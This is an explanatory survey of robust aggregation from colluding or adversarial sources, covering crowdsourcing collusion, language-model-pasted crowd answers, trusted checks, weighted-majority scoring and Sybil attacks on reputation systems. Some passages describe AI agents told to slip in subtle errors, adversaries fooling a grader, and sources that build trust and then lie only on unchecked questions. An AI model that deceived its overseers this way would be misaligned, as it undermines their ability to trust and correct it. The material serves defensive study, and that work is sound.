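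Honest workers can also make correlated errors because some questions are harder than others. Suppose everyone is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 45% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Their average accuracy is 70%, but two workers agree 70.5% of the time instead of the 58% expected if their errors were independent. A collector who assumes independence would estimate their accuracy at 82% and be overconfident in the final labels. Some later models give each question its own difficulty to account for this, but that does not help against copying.

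### Why an honest majority is still necessary

Even when errors are independent, the labels alone cannot show which workers are telling the truth. The agreement rates of 58%, 58% and 52% in the first example fit accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, but they fit 10%, 40% and 40% equally well if every true label is reversed. Both explanations predict the same answers, so collecting more answers does not help.

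Karger and colleagues rule out the reversed explanation by assuming that workers are right more than half the time on average. They suggest that this follows automatically if "truth" means whatever most of the crowd would say. That definition may be reasonable for a question of taste, but it doesn't help a collector who worries that most of the crowd is lying.

Collusion creates a second ambiguity. In the example with nine workers, either five workers are right 70% of the time and the other four are colluding, or four workers are always right and the other five are colluding on poor answers. If the collector assumes that at most four workers collude, only the first explanation is possible. But if five are actually colluding, this assumption leads the collector to trust them over the four honest workers.

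An honest majority makes it possible in principle to estimate workers' reliability even when the others collude perfectly. Kleindessner and Awasthi's algorithm tolerates collusion by almost half of the workers, and its estimates of the honest workers' error rates converge to the true values. It requires that honest workers make independent errors, that each is equally accurate on every question, and that most workers answer most of the questions. The last condition is rarely met on large platforms.

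### Finding the colluders

One practical defence is to remove suspicious workers before aggregating the labels. Jagabathula and colleagues give each worker a reputation based on penalties for disagreeing with others, then filter out those with unusual patterns. Their method assumes an honest majority. When every worker answers the same number of questions and every question gets the same number of answers, the reputations of honest workers match their true reliability. Filtering made several existing aggregation methods significantly more accurate on real data, but it cannot remove adversaries whose answers look just like those of honest workers.

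Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, instead make the reliability estimates themselves robust. They use the rule that, for two independent workers, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their values of s. The table of these products for all pairs is a rank-one matrix, meaning that one list of numbers determines every entry. Some entries are missing because some pairs have no questions in common, and each adversary can corrupt its whole row and column.

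To estimate one worker's s, the method divides each product in that worker's row by the current estimate of the other worker's s. This gives one value for each other worker. The method discards the F highest and F lowest values, averages the rest, and repeats this for every worker until the estimates settle.

Suppose seven honest workers are right 70% of the time, so that s = 0.4 for each, and two others submit the same random sheet. Once the estimates for the honest workers are correct, comparing an honest worker with each of the other six gives a value of 0.16/0.4 = 0.4, while comparing them with each copier gives 0. Discarding the two highest and two lowest values leaves four values of 0.4, the correct value. With four copiers and five honest workers, each honest worker is compared with four copiers and four honest workers, so trimming cannot isolate the correct value.

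This method is very similar to the discard-and-average method for approximate agreement and needs the same kind of network. It recovers the honest workers' values if and only if the network of comparisons is (2F + 1)-robust and no worker's comparisons include more than F adversaries. If the collector chooses a sparse set of comparisons at random, the tolerable share of adversaries among n workers is roughly 1/(2 ln ln n). This share falls very slowly as the crowd grows, and is still about 16% for ten billion workers.

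Ma and Olshevsky added artificial adversaries to 17 real datasets, and their method had the lowest error on 16 of them. The exception was a dataset whose original workers were unreliable. Without added adversaries, other methods sometimes did better. In simulations, the most damaging adversaries coordinated closely, gave the right answer less than half the time, and shared questions with many other workers. Assigning questions at random makes it harder for adversaries to overlap with so many workers. Review sites lack this protection because their users choose what to rate.

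Traganitis and Giannakis drop the assumption that each honest worker has a single accuracy, and look for workers who do not fit the full Dawid–Skene model. If there are K possible labels, an honest worker's confusion matrix has only K² entries, and these determine how often that worker should agree with the other workers. Honest workers' agreement rates therefore follow a restricted pattern that colluders usually break. The method sorts the workers into two groups and treats the larger as honest. If the collector knows that a particular worker is honest, it can choose that worker's group instead, even if that group is smaller.

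The method then combines the suspected colluders' answers into a single set and counts it as one additional worker. This limits the damage if some of the suspects were honest. In the example with four copiers, it would leave five honest workers and one spammer, which Dawid–Skene can handle.

The method needs more than K² honest workers, where K is the number of possible labels, so five labels require at least 26. It also assumes that colluders cannot see the honest workers' answers. In simulations, it found nearly all the colluders who answered correctly on the items they were not coordinating to lie about. Traganitis and Giannakis also tested colluders who imitated honest workers on those items, including their independent mistakes. When these colluders lied about only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in the same group and detected none of the colluders. An adversary who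 cares about only a few items could therefore go unnoticed.

### Answers pasted from language models

Workers who paste in answers from a language model can produce the same pattern as colluders without contacting one another. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models on a text-summarisation task. Multiple-choice labels have no writing style that could identify these workers.

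Zhang and colleagues propose that the requester, who pays for the labels, run a language model on the same questions. Their score then rewards agreement between workers that the model's answers do not explain. For each worker, it repeatedly does the following:

1. Pick a question the worker answered, and add a point if a randomly chosen peer gave a matching answer to it.
2. Pick a different question on which the model gave the same answer as on the first, and subtract a point if the peer's answer to that question matches the worker's answer to the first.

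Suppose honest workers call 60% of the comments that a model labels toxic "toxic" themselves. A worker who copies the model's labels calls all of these comments toxic, and so matches an honest peer 60% of the time, whether the peer labeled the same comment or a different one from this group. The points therefore cancel out. Honest workers match each other more often on the same comment because they respond to details that the model's label does not capture.

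The researchers tested this on comments that workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on comparisons between chatbot answers. They replaced some of the original workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% pasted in answers from GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that each method ranks an original worker above a cheater. The figures in brackets are the 10th percentile across different mixes of cheaters.

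| Task | Dawid–Skene | Peer agreement | Peer agreement, given GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive comments | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic comments | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Chatbot comparisons | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The new score's advantage is small for comments but large for chatbot comparisons. On the comparisons, Dawid–Skene and ordinary peer agreement sometimes scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank cheaters above the original workers. Both got worse as more workers pasted in answers. But Dawid–Skene often did better than the new score when the cheaters answered at random or favoured the most common label.

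The guarantee for the new score requires that, after removing the agreement explained by the requester's model, honest workers agree with each other more than pasted answers agree with honest answers or with each other. In the tests, this was generally true when the requester and the cheaters used the same model. When they used different models, pasted answers often still agreed substantially with human answers, so a requester who guesses the wrong model may credit cheaters with human effort.

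The guarantee also covers only workers who paste in answers or respond without looking at the question. It does not cover workers who answer honestly first and then strategically blend in the model's answers, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching them may require the requester to verify a substantial number of answers.

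## What trusted checks buy when most sources are adversarial

An adversarial majority can imitate honest sources reporting a different value. Suppose only three of the nine sources are honest, and they report 99, 100 and 101. Three adversaries report 199, 200 and 201, and the other three report 299, 300 and 301. The median is then 200, which is an adversary's report. The three trios match what honest sources would report if the truth were 100, 200 and 300 respectively, so no rule can identify the honest trio from the reports alone.

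The reports still narrow the answer to three serious candidates. A single trusted measurement, even one off by 10 or 20, would settle which is right. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) found that for many problems, symmetries like this are the only real obstacle when honest sources are in the minority. The collector can accept a short list of candidates, check a few items, or record how accurate the reports were once the true answers are known.

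### A short list that contains a good answer

Charikar and colleagues built on an idea from 2008 called list-decodable learning, in which the collector outputs several candidate answers. At least one is guaranteed to be close to the truth, but nothing indicates which one.

If a share α of the sources is honest, the list must contain about 1/α candidates. It cannot be much shorter, because the adversaries can split into groups the size of the honest one and have each group report what honest sources would if a different answer were true. This gives three equally believable groups when α = 1/3 and a hundred when α = 1%. The list need not be much longer. A candidate is plausible only if at least a share α of the reports looks like honest reports centred on it. When candidates are far apart, each report can support only one of them, so the number of plausible candidates is at most about 1/α.

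The guarantee is weaker for candidates that are close together, because the same reports can support several of them. If the collector knows only that the honest reports have a standard deviation of at most σ, the best candidate's error is of order σ/√α. Ignoring constants, this is ten standard deviations when 1% of sources are honest. If the honest reports are normally distributed, the error is of order √log(1/α) standard deviations, or about two in the same case.

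A longer list can reduce the error. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) proved that for normal data with known variance, an error of ε standard deviations requires a list whose length is exponential in log²(1/α)/ε². They were also the first to show that this length does not depend on how many components each report has. But halving the error raises the length to roughly its fourth power, so a list of 100 candidates would grow to about 100 million.

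A list of candidates is most useful to a collector who also has a little trusted data, a setting Charikar and colleagues call the semi-verified model. They note that about log m verified reports are enough to choose among m candidates. Each verified report has some chance of ruling out any given wrong candidate, so each one reduces the number of wrong candidates by a constant factor on average.

This can save a lot of checking when reports have many components. With trusted reports alone, the collector would need about 10,000 reports to estimate 10,000 components with a total error of one standard deviation. Choosing from a list of 100 candidates takes on the order of ten trusted reports, though the answer is then only as accurate as the best candidate. Chen and colleagues show that their longer lists can be narrowed in the same way, but their algorithm needs exponentially more untrusted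 data as the list grows, so the result is mainly theoretical for now.

### Checking a few items by hand

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, applied the idea to crowdsourcing. A manager has a large collection of items, such as essays or product reviews, and wants to find the best, say the top 20%. Each rater scores a random selection of them. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, and the rest may collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The manager can also rate a few items personally.

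The ratings form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, and most cells are empty. If there are a million items and each rater scores 100 of them, two raters have about a 1% chance of sharing an item. The collector therefore can't compare raters pair by pair, as the methods for judging workers from their labels do.

Steinhardt and colleagues instead imagine a completed table in which each row marks one rater's top 20% of items. Reliable raters broadly agree on the ranking, so their rows would be nearly identical. The algorithm looks for a table that fits the observed ratings and is low-rank, meaning that a few patterns account for most of the rows. Finding the lowest-rank table directly is too hard, so the algorithm limits the nuclear norm, a related quantity that is easier to compute with. Pooling the raters this way fills the gaps in each row and averages out individual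 mistakes.

Every rater's row must also have the same number of marked items. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.

The completed table may contain several large blocs of like-minded raters. At most 1/α separate blocs can be as large as the reliable one, so the manager again has a short list of candidates. The manager rates a random sample of items, then scores each row by adding up those ratings for the items marked in that row. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring rows, up to a share α of all raters, and combines them into a final selection.

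Suppose the collection is six films and the manager wants the best three. The reliable bloc marks A, B and C. A colluding bloc marks A, B and F, because its members want to promote F. The manager can identify the reliable bloc from a good rating for C or a bad one for F, but not from rating A or B, which both blocs marked. The manager rates last, so the colluders can't adjust their marks to the result.

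Under the main theorem, the average quality of the selection is at most ε below that of the true best items, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 99% probability. The manager has to rate about log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) items, where β is the share of items the manager wants. That number does not depend on how many raters or items there are. With α = β = 20% and ε = 0.1, it is about 2,800, ignoring constants.

The weak point is the number of items each rater must rate. This number doesn't grow with the size of the crowd either, provided there are as many raters as items, but it is proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴). In the same example, that comes to over six million ratings each, so the theorem is no use for a collection with fewer than six million items. Steinhardt and colleagues think the true requirement is probably much lower, and the formula they consider plausible gives about 800.

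The theorem allows reliable raters to be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order, but it requires their errors to be independent. If the same forged photograph fools all of them, their bloc marks the wrong item, and the manager may have no better bloc to choose. The manager's checks can show that even the best bloc is poor, but they can't improve it.

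For yes/no items, a few trusted checks can be enough even when almost no reviewers are honest. Meister and Valiant (2017) suppose in *A Data Prism* that each reviewer judges r randomly chosen items. If honest reviewers make no mistakes, the collector can recover nearly all the answers as long as the honest share exceeds 1/2^r. When each reviewer judges ten items, that threshold is one reviewer in 1,024.

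When each reviewer answers two questions, more than a quarter of the reviewers must be honest. Any two questions have four possible pairs of answers. If more than a quarter of the reviewers are honest, the true pair gets more than a quarter of the responses, so at least one other pair gets less than a quarter, and the collector can rule it out. Doing this for every two questions leaves only a few substantially different answer sheets, and a fixed number of verified answers is enough to choose among them. In one of Meister and Valiant's examples, the remaining sheets are "all true" and "all false", and one verified answer decides between them. If exactly a quarter of the reviewers are honest, the adversaries can make all four pairs equally common, and the responses then contain no information.

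The method needs many reviewers for every combination of r items, so the crowd must be enormous. For 1,000 items, that means at least about a million reviewers if each reviews two items, and about 10³⁰ if each reviews ten. Mistakes by honest reviewers also raise the share of reviewers who must be honest. With ten items each, that share rises from one in 1,024 to one in 357 if honest reviewers are wrong 10% of the time.

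All these methods guarantee only that the result is good on the whole, so an adversary who cares about just a few items may still succeed. Suppose a bloc ranks a million items correctly except for 100 that it wants to promote. The manager's 2,800 random checks have only a 24% chance of including any of the 100. Even if the final selection contains all of them, they make up 0.05% of the 200,000 chosen items, well within the allowed error.

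### Answer keys

Crowdsourcing platforms more often use gold questions, which are ordinary-looking tasks whose answers the requester already knows. Each worker gets some, and the requester drops workers who do badly. Suppose workers must get at least eight out of ten yes/no gold questions right. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, while someone who flips a coin has a 5% chance. This works no matter how many workers are bad, because the requester compares each worker's answers with the known answers instead of with other workers' answers.

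The approach needs questions with one correct answer. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that it makes little sense for tasks such as translating a paragraph, where many different responses could be equally good. People also often reasonably disagree when comparing language models' answers, so *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using only comparisons whose answer is highly certain as checks. However, workers may learn to recognise unusually clear-cut questions as tests.

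Checks deter lying only if the sources can't tell which questions are checks. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can identify a gold set by exploiting its small size. Suppose a requester has 50 gold questions and 10,000 ordinary ones, and gives each worker 10 gold questions and 90 ordinary ones. If 40 workers compare the questions they received, each gold question will have appeared eight times on average, and each ordinary question less than once. The workers can then answer the gold questions carefully and lie on everything else, and the requester will rate them as excellent. Retiring gold questions after a few uses prevents this, but the requester must then keep paying for new ones.

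### Learning the truth after each question

Sometimes the truth arrives by itself. A weather forecaster's prediction for Tuesday can be scored on Wednesday. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, gave a simple way to use such feedback:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each yes/no question, choose the answer with the larger total weight behind it.
3. When the truth comes out, halve the weight of every source that was wrong.

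If the best of n sources makes m mistakes, the collector makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. When the best source makes five mistakes, this bound is about 28 with 100 sources and about 60 with a million, even if the other 999,999 are all colluding adversaries.

*Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013) gives a short proof that tracks the total weight, which starts at n. Whenever the collector is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer. That weight is halved, so the total falls to at most three quarters of its previous value. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most n(3/4)^M. It is also at least (1/2)^m, the weight of the best source. Solving n(3/4)^M ≥ (1/2)^m for M gives the bound.

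This argument does not require an honest majority, independent errors or consistent behaviour. The bound improves if several sources are good. If a fifth of the sources make at most five mistakes each, then by the same reasoning log₂ 5 replaces log₂ n in the bound, and the collector makes at most 17 mistakes however many sources there are.

The guarantee is relative to the best source, so it helps little if every source is poor. The factor of 2.41 also weakens the guarantee over long periods. If the best source is wrong 30% of the time, the bound allows the collector to be wrong 72% of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin.

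The collector can fix most of this by following one source at random, picked with probability proportional to its weight. When the weight is almost evenly split, adversaries can make the deterministic rule wrong every time, but the random choice is wrong only about half the time. A gentler penalty also helps. If the collector multiplies the weight of a wrong source by 0.95 instead of 0.5, then over 10,000 questions with 100 sources, of which the best makes 3,000 mistakes, the expected number of mistakes is at most about 3,170. The excess over the best source is called regret. Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, describes a version that adjusts the penalty as it goes. With n sources, the best of which makes m mistakes, it keeps the regret to about ln n plus a multiple of √(m ln n), so the regret per question shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows.

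*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested a related method on teams of five AI agents, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors. After each question, a stronger language model graded the team's answer, and the system raised or lowered each agent's credibility according to its contribution. Accuracy improved in nearly every setting, rising from 23% to 42% on one set of school mathematics problems. The system treats the grader's judgment as correct, so an adversary who can fool the grader will gain credibility by lying.

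### Sources that earn trust before they lie

An adversary who knows that the collector keeps score can build up a good record before it starts lying. Suppose seven of nine sources are adversarial. The adversaries answer the first 200 questions correctly, while the two honest sources make ten mistakes each. Under the halving rule, each adversary still has a weight of 1 and each honest source has a weight of 1/1,024. If the adversaries then start lying together, the collector gets the next 12 questions wrong, even if both honest sources get them all right.

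This is within the mistake bound, which would allow 31 mistakes here. But the bound counts every mistake equally. If question 201 decides whether to approve a dangerous drug and the others were trivial, the collector has made few mistakes but got the one important question wrong. Weighting each mistake by its loss does not solve the problem, because the log n term is then multiplied by the largest possible loss, so the bound still allows one or two disastrous mistakes.

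Littlestone and Warmuth also gave a variant that never lets a weight fall below a threshold, so a source with a poor record can regain influence quickly. Its mistake bound covers cases where the best source changes over time, and grows by order log n with each change. This shortens the damage after a trusted source starts lying, but it doesn't prevent the first mistake, and a liar can regain influence just as quickly.

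An adversary can also alternate between honesty and lies indefinitely. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) studies a system with one honest expert and one malicious expert who knows the true answers. It distinguishes an adversary who plans all its lies in advance from one who decides as it goes. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, worked out how much an adversary who decides as it goes can gain when the collector takes a weighted average of the two experts' answers. A plan fixed in advance gains nothing in the long run, and the collector's average error equals the honest expert's error rate.

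The malicious expert does more damage if it decides when to lie as it goes. It lies when its weight is high, then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake and the weights swing back. If the honest expert is right 80% of the time and each mistake halves the weight of the expert who made it, this strategy raises the collector's long-run error from 20% to 22.7%. Under the general bound for weighted averaging, the error cannot exceed 27.7%, whatever the adversary does. The adversary gains because the weights change so much after each mistake, and Bayraktar and colleagues prove that a version with an adaptive penalty removes this gain in the long run.

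### Questions that never get an answer

The collector can keep score by checking only some of the questions. Suppose it checks a random tenth of them, chosen after the sources have replied, and updates the weights only on those questions. With 100 sources and a best source that makes five mistakes, the expected number of mistakes is at most about 172, compared with 28 when the collector learns every answer. The log₂ n term in the bound is ten times larger because the collector learns from only one question in ten.

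The calculation assumes that any question might be checked, but many of the questions people ask experts can't be. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government rejected, and a forecast for 2080 can't be scored in time to be useful. A source that is accurate on every checkable question and lies only on the rest never loses weight. Its record is evidence about its answers to the uncheckable questions only if the collector has some other reason to think it treats both kinds alike.

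## Many identities under one controller: Sybil attacks on reputation

Scoring sources only works if each name stays with one controller. On many websites anyone can open an account in a minute, so a source with a ruined record can return under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, illustrates this with a game in which two players who cooperate get 1 each, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 2. A cheat who changes names after every round can get 2 each time, which beats cooperating unless a new account costs at least 1, a fee that honest newcomers would also have to pay.

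In a Sybil attack, one controller runs many accounts. Suppose one of the two adversaries in the nine-source example registers ten extra accounts. The collector then receives 19 reports, of which 12 are false. If the false reports are all 1,000, the median is 1,000. A trimmed mean that still discards two reports from each end gives 700.

An attacker would need far fewer accounts if the members had to reach agreement without signatures or a collector. Two extra accounts would then be enough, because a group needs at least 13 members to tolerate four traitors and this one has 11. Weighted majority voting is less vulnerable to extra accounts, since its mistake bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of sources, but it works only if the true answers are revealed.

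### What strangers can prove about themselves

Douceur asked what a computer on a large network can learn about strangers who contact it. The model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives within a known time, nobody can block anyone else, and members can sign messages with cryptographic keys that nobody can forge. But one machine can hold a thousand keys, so signatures that link messages to the same key can't show that two keys belong to different owners, and nothing else in the model can either.

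Without a trusted authority, two machines can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one machine could not. Douceur describes three such tests. The collector can demand a reply within a short time, ask each identity to store a large amount of unique data, or set each one a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve and very little to check.

Resource tests limit the number of identities but cannot restrict everyone to one. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to pass, so an attacker with 11 times that machine's resources can pass it 11 times and gain ten extra accounts.

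The collector also has to test every identity at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzle under any number of names, one after another. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the collector can keep asking for random excerpts of the stored data. But these tests only work if they take up most of each member's storage, which leaves little room for anything useful.

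Letting existing members vouch for new ones fails once attackers control enough member identities. If the collector accepts anyone vouched for by three members, three attackers who are already members can vouch for as many fake identities as they like. Two attackers can do the same if together they have five times the resources of the weakest member, since they can then pass the tests under at least three names.

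Vouching also requires all the honest members to run their tests at the same time. Otherwise, even an attacker with the weakest machine can present a different identity to each group of honest members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, the attacker can present one identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities accepted. A system that tolerates one third of its identities being false would then tolerate only one attacker in 300 real members.

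Douceur concludes that large systems of strangers cannot meet these conditions in practice, so they need a central authority to certify identities. That authority may be implicit, as in one storage system of the time that derived identities from internet addresses and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. Douceur warns that a change to internet addresses, planned for privacy, would undermine that protection.

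### Copying the graph

A reputation system is meant to replace an authority with members' ratings of one another. The ratings form a graph in which an arrow from one member to another represents trust. A reputation function uses the graph to compute a score for each member.

A reputation function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, so that renaming the members changes nothing. It is rank-sybilproof if nobody can use extra identities to catch up with a member who was ahead. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, apart from trivial ones that give everyone the same score.

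In the proof, the attacker copies the whole graph. Suppose the top seller on a website has praise from 500 customers, who have praise from others. The attacker creates a fake seller, 500 fake customers and a fake version of everyone else, all rating one another exactly as the real members do. The fake seller now has the same pattern of ratings around it as the real one, so a symmetric function must give them the same score. Loiseau reports that the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

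PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, is a symmetric function. It scores each page by the share of time a visitor would spend there if they followed links at random and occasionally started again somewhere else. An attacker can trap the visitor by creating Sybils that link only to the attacker's page, and linking only to them from that page. If the visitor continues with probability 85% at each step, then once they reach the attacker's page, they will visit it 3.6 times on average before starting again, counting the first visit.

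EigenTrust applies the same method to file-sharing networks, but the visitor always starts from members the operators trust. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman (2007) tested this trap on EigenTrust in a simulated market. One Sybil measurably raised an attacker's score, and 50 Sybils more than doubled it. Traupman attributes the weakness to symmetry, because every user's query starts from the same members. The copying argument doesn't strictly apply, since a copy of a trusted member is not trusted. But the simulation shows that starting from trusted members is not enough if members can still raise their own scores.

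The starting members are also tempting targets. In the simulation, Sybils created by a starting member had about nine times the reputation of Sybils created by anyone else, and the creator lost only about 5% of their own score by making them.

### Trust as a flow

Scores based on maximum flow prevent this kind of inflation. Each arrow has a capacity, like a pipe, and a member's score is the largest amount that can flow to them from a trusted member.

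Suppose the collector trusts Ann with 5 units and Ben with 3. Ann trusts Carl with 4 and Mallory, an attacker, with 2. Ben trusts Mallory with 1. Carl's score is 4, and Mallory's is 3 because 2 units can reach her through Ann and 1 through Ben.

Mallory now creates ten Sybils and declares 1,000 units of trust in each. Each Sybil gets a score of 3, and Mallory's score stays at 3, because all flow to them must first pass through the two pipes from Ann and Ben. Mallory can widen those pipes only by winning more trust from real members. Copying the graph doesn't help, because the flow still starts at the real collector.

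Maximum flow is therefore value-sybilproof, so extra identities cannot give the attacker or any Sybil a higher score than the attacker would have alone. But Mallory can overtake others by lowering their scores. Suppose Dana gets 3 units of trust from Mallory and 1 from Ben, for a score of 4. If Mallory redirects the 3 units to a Sybil, Dana's score falls to 1. For this reason Loiseau lists maximum flow as not rank-sybilproof, although Stannat, Ileri and colleagues call it rank-sybilproof in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021).

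PathRank, which ranks members by the length of their shortest path from the starting point, has both properties. Anyone on the shortest path to Dana is already closer to the start than Dana, so they cannot raise their own rank by cutting the path. The drawback is that PathRank ignores how many separate paths support a member.

Neither property limits the Sybils' combined voting weight. If the collector weights votes by maximum-flow scores, Mallory and the ten Sybils have 33 units of weight, while Ann, Ben and Carl have 12. The collector can avoid this by computing a single flow shared by all the voters. Only 8 units leave the collector, and at most 3 of them can reach Mallory and the Sybils, however many Sybils there are. This restores the bound on the adversarial share that a median or majority vote requires.

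Flow-based scores have two practical drawbacks. They take much longer to compute than PageRank on large networks, as Traupman notes, and each user may see different scores. They also depend on the judgment of people near the starting point. If Ann trusted Mallory with 5 units, Mallory could receive up to 6 of the 8 units.

### When trust can be spent

In file-sharing networks and similar systems, members work for one another, and a good score entitles them to receive work. An attacker in such a system cares about how much work all the Sybils can consume together.

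*On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) describes a simple attack. Mallory does 10 units of work for Ivan, who then believes some of what Mallory says about others. Mallory creates a Sybil and reports that it did 10 units of work for Mallory. Ivan rewards the Sybil with work, and once it has used up its score, Mallory creates another.

Seuken and Parkes prove that some attack of this kind exists whenever a scoring method has four properties:

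1. Members with no recorded interactions do not affect anyone's score.
2. From Ivan's point of view, renaming the other members changes nothing. (Ivan's own position is fixed, so maximum flow qualifies.)
3. A single positive report from someone Ivan knows can raise a stranger's score above the default.
4. Nobody gains by making false reports.

The proof starts with an honest stranger, Kim, who performs real work for Mallory. Mallory reports this work, and by the third property Kim's score rises. The proof assumes this rise is enough for Ivan to work for Kim. It then replaces Kim with a Sybil that has done nothing. Ivan sees the same graph with one name changed, so he must work for the Sybil too.

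Seuken and Parkes call an attack strongly beneficial if it requires no work, or if repeating it makes the gain grow without limit relative to the work done. They count this attack as requiring no work, since the Sybil did none. Stannat and colleagues object that Mallory first had to do 10 units of real work to be believed, and that this work should count. If one Sybil then consumes 10 units, Mallory has only broken even. The four properties don't guarantee that Ivan would also reward a second Sybil, so the attack is at best weakly beneficial, with a gain limited to some multiple of the work done. According to Stannat and colleagues, Seuken and Parkes agreed with this correction.

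The impossibility returns under the stronger assumption that adding a second Sybil does not lower the first one's score. Mallory's 10 units of work can then support 100 Sybils that consume 10 units each, and the potential gain is unlimited. Stannat and colleagues point out that several existing maximum-flow methods satisfy this assumption.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had already changed their definition to include the attacker's earlier work. They distinguish strong transitive trust, under which Mallory's good standing can earn work for any number of strangers whom Mallory recommends, from weak transitive trust, under which it only has to earn work for one. Under the strong kind, strongly beneficial attacks are unavoidable if false reports bring no benefit.

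They also give a method that achieves the weak kind and resists strongly beneficial attacks. Each time Ivan works for someone because of Mallory's report, Ivan trusts Mallory's recommendations less. Mallory's 10 units of work can therefore earn only a limited amount for all the Sybils combined. The limit also disadvantages some honest newcomers, since a reliable member's credit may have run out by the hundredth person they recommend.

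Mallory can still make a limited gain, because recommending a Sybil does not reduce Mallory's own score. A second version of the method does reduce it, which removes the gain. But then every recommendation also lowers an honest member's score, so honest members do better by not reporting work that others did for them. Seuken and Parkes prove that under the first two properties no method can combine weak transitive trust, resistance to weakly beneficial attacks and a guarantee that members never gain from false reports.

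### Limiting the damage

Since prevention is difficult, many systems try to limit what Sybils can achieve. One approach uses social networks and assumes that an attacker can create any number of accounts but persuade only a few real people to connect with them. Suppose honest members have 10,000 connections among themselves and ten to the attacker's accounts. A random walk of 20 steps from a typical honest member has about a 1% chance of reaching the attacker's accounts, whether there are a hundred of them or a million. The collector can therefore give little weight to accounts that such walks rarely reach.

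The method also assumes that the honest members form one well-connected community. A village whose residents know mostly one another looks much like a cluster of Sybils, so the method may exclude honest people. An attacker who persuades enough real users to accept friend requests will pass as an ordinary member.

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami took a different approach in 2007 with the influence limiter, designed for recommender systems. The system predicts whether a user will like an item, and the user's own rating later provides the answer. Raters give their predictions in turn. Each rater has a reputation, which starts very small and is the largest fraction of the gap between the running prediction and their own that they can close. A rater with a reputation of 0.01 who predicts 1 when the running prediction is 0.5 moves it to 0.505.

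Once the answer is known, each rater's reputation rises or falls by how much better or worse their prediction was than the one they inherited, multiplied by their influence. With squared error as the loss, the harm a rater does is never more than the reputation they lose. Reputation cannot fall below zero, so over any number of items a rater's net harm cannot exceed their starting reputation. If each rater starts with a reputation of 0.001, a thousand Sybils can together do no more net harm than one completely wrong prediction. Copying an earlier rater earns little reputation, because the running prediction already reflects that rater's opinion.

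But honest raters also start with almost no influence. If the running prediction is always 0.5 and a rater is always exactly right, their reputation grows by 25% per item, so it takes 31 items to rise from 0.001 to 1. The guarantee also depends on the number of accounts, since a million Sybils could do a thousand times as much harm as a thousand. The operator still has to limit registrations or choose a starting reputation small enough for the largest attack it expects.

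*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) extends this kind of guarantee to users who must decide whether to interact with one another. Each user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user and does not depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share a system.

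Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, limit the gain from Sybils in scores based on random walks from a trusted starting point. They make three changes:

- The walk chooses among a member's ratings in proportion to their size, so Sybils that an attacker rates side by side have to share the attacker's visitors.
- The walk stops with a fixed probability at each step. If this is 40%, a chain of Sybils gets 60% as many visitors as the attacker at the first link, 36% at the second, and so on. The total is at most 1.5 times the attacker's own visitors, however long the chain is.
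- Members whom most walks reach through one particular person lose part of their score. A 50% penalty would cut the total for the chain to 0.75.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested these changes on three years of forum activity by 2,057 participants in MakerDAO, an online organisation that runs a digital currency. In each simulation, one of the ten most reputable members turned attacker and created up to 50 Sybils. Stopping walks early limited the attacker's gain, and the penalty for relying on one person reduced it further, with less distortion of the other scores. However, the penalty also applies to honest newcomers who know only one member.

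Several reputation systems give less weight to old ratings. This made the attacks more profitable because the attacker could create new Sybils every week, and the weighting favoured these over long-standing honest members.

### What to count instead of names

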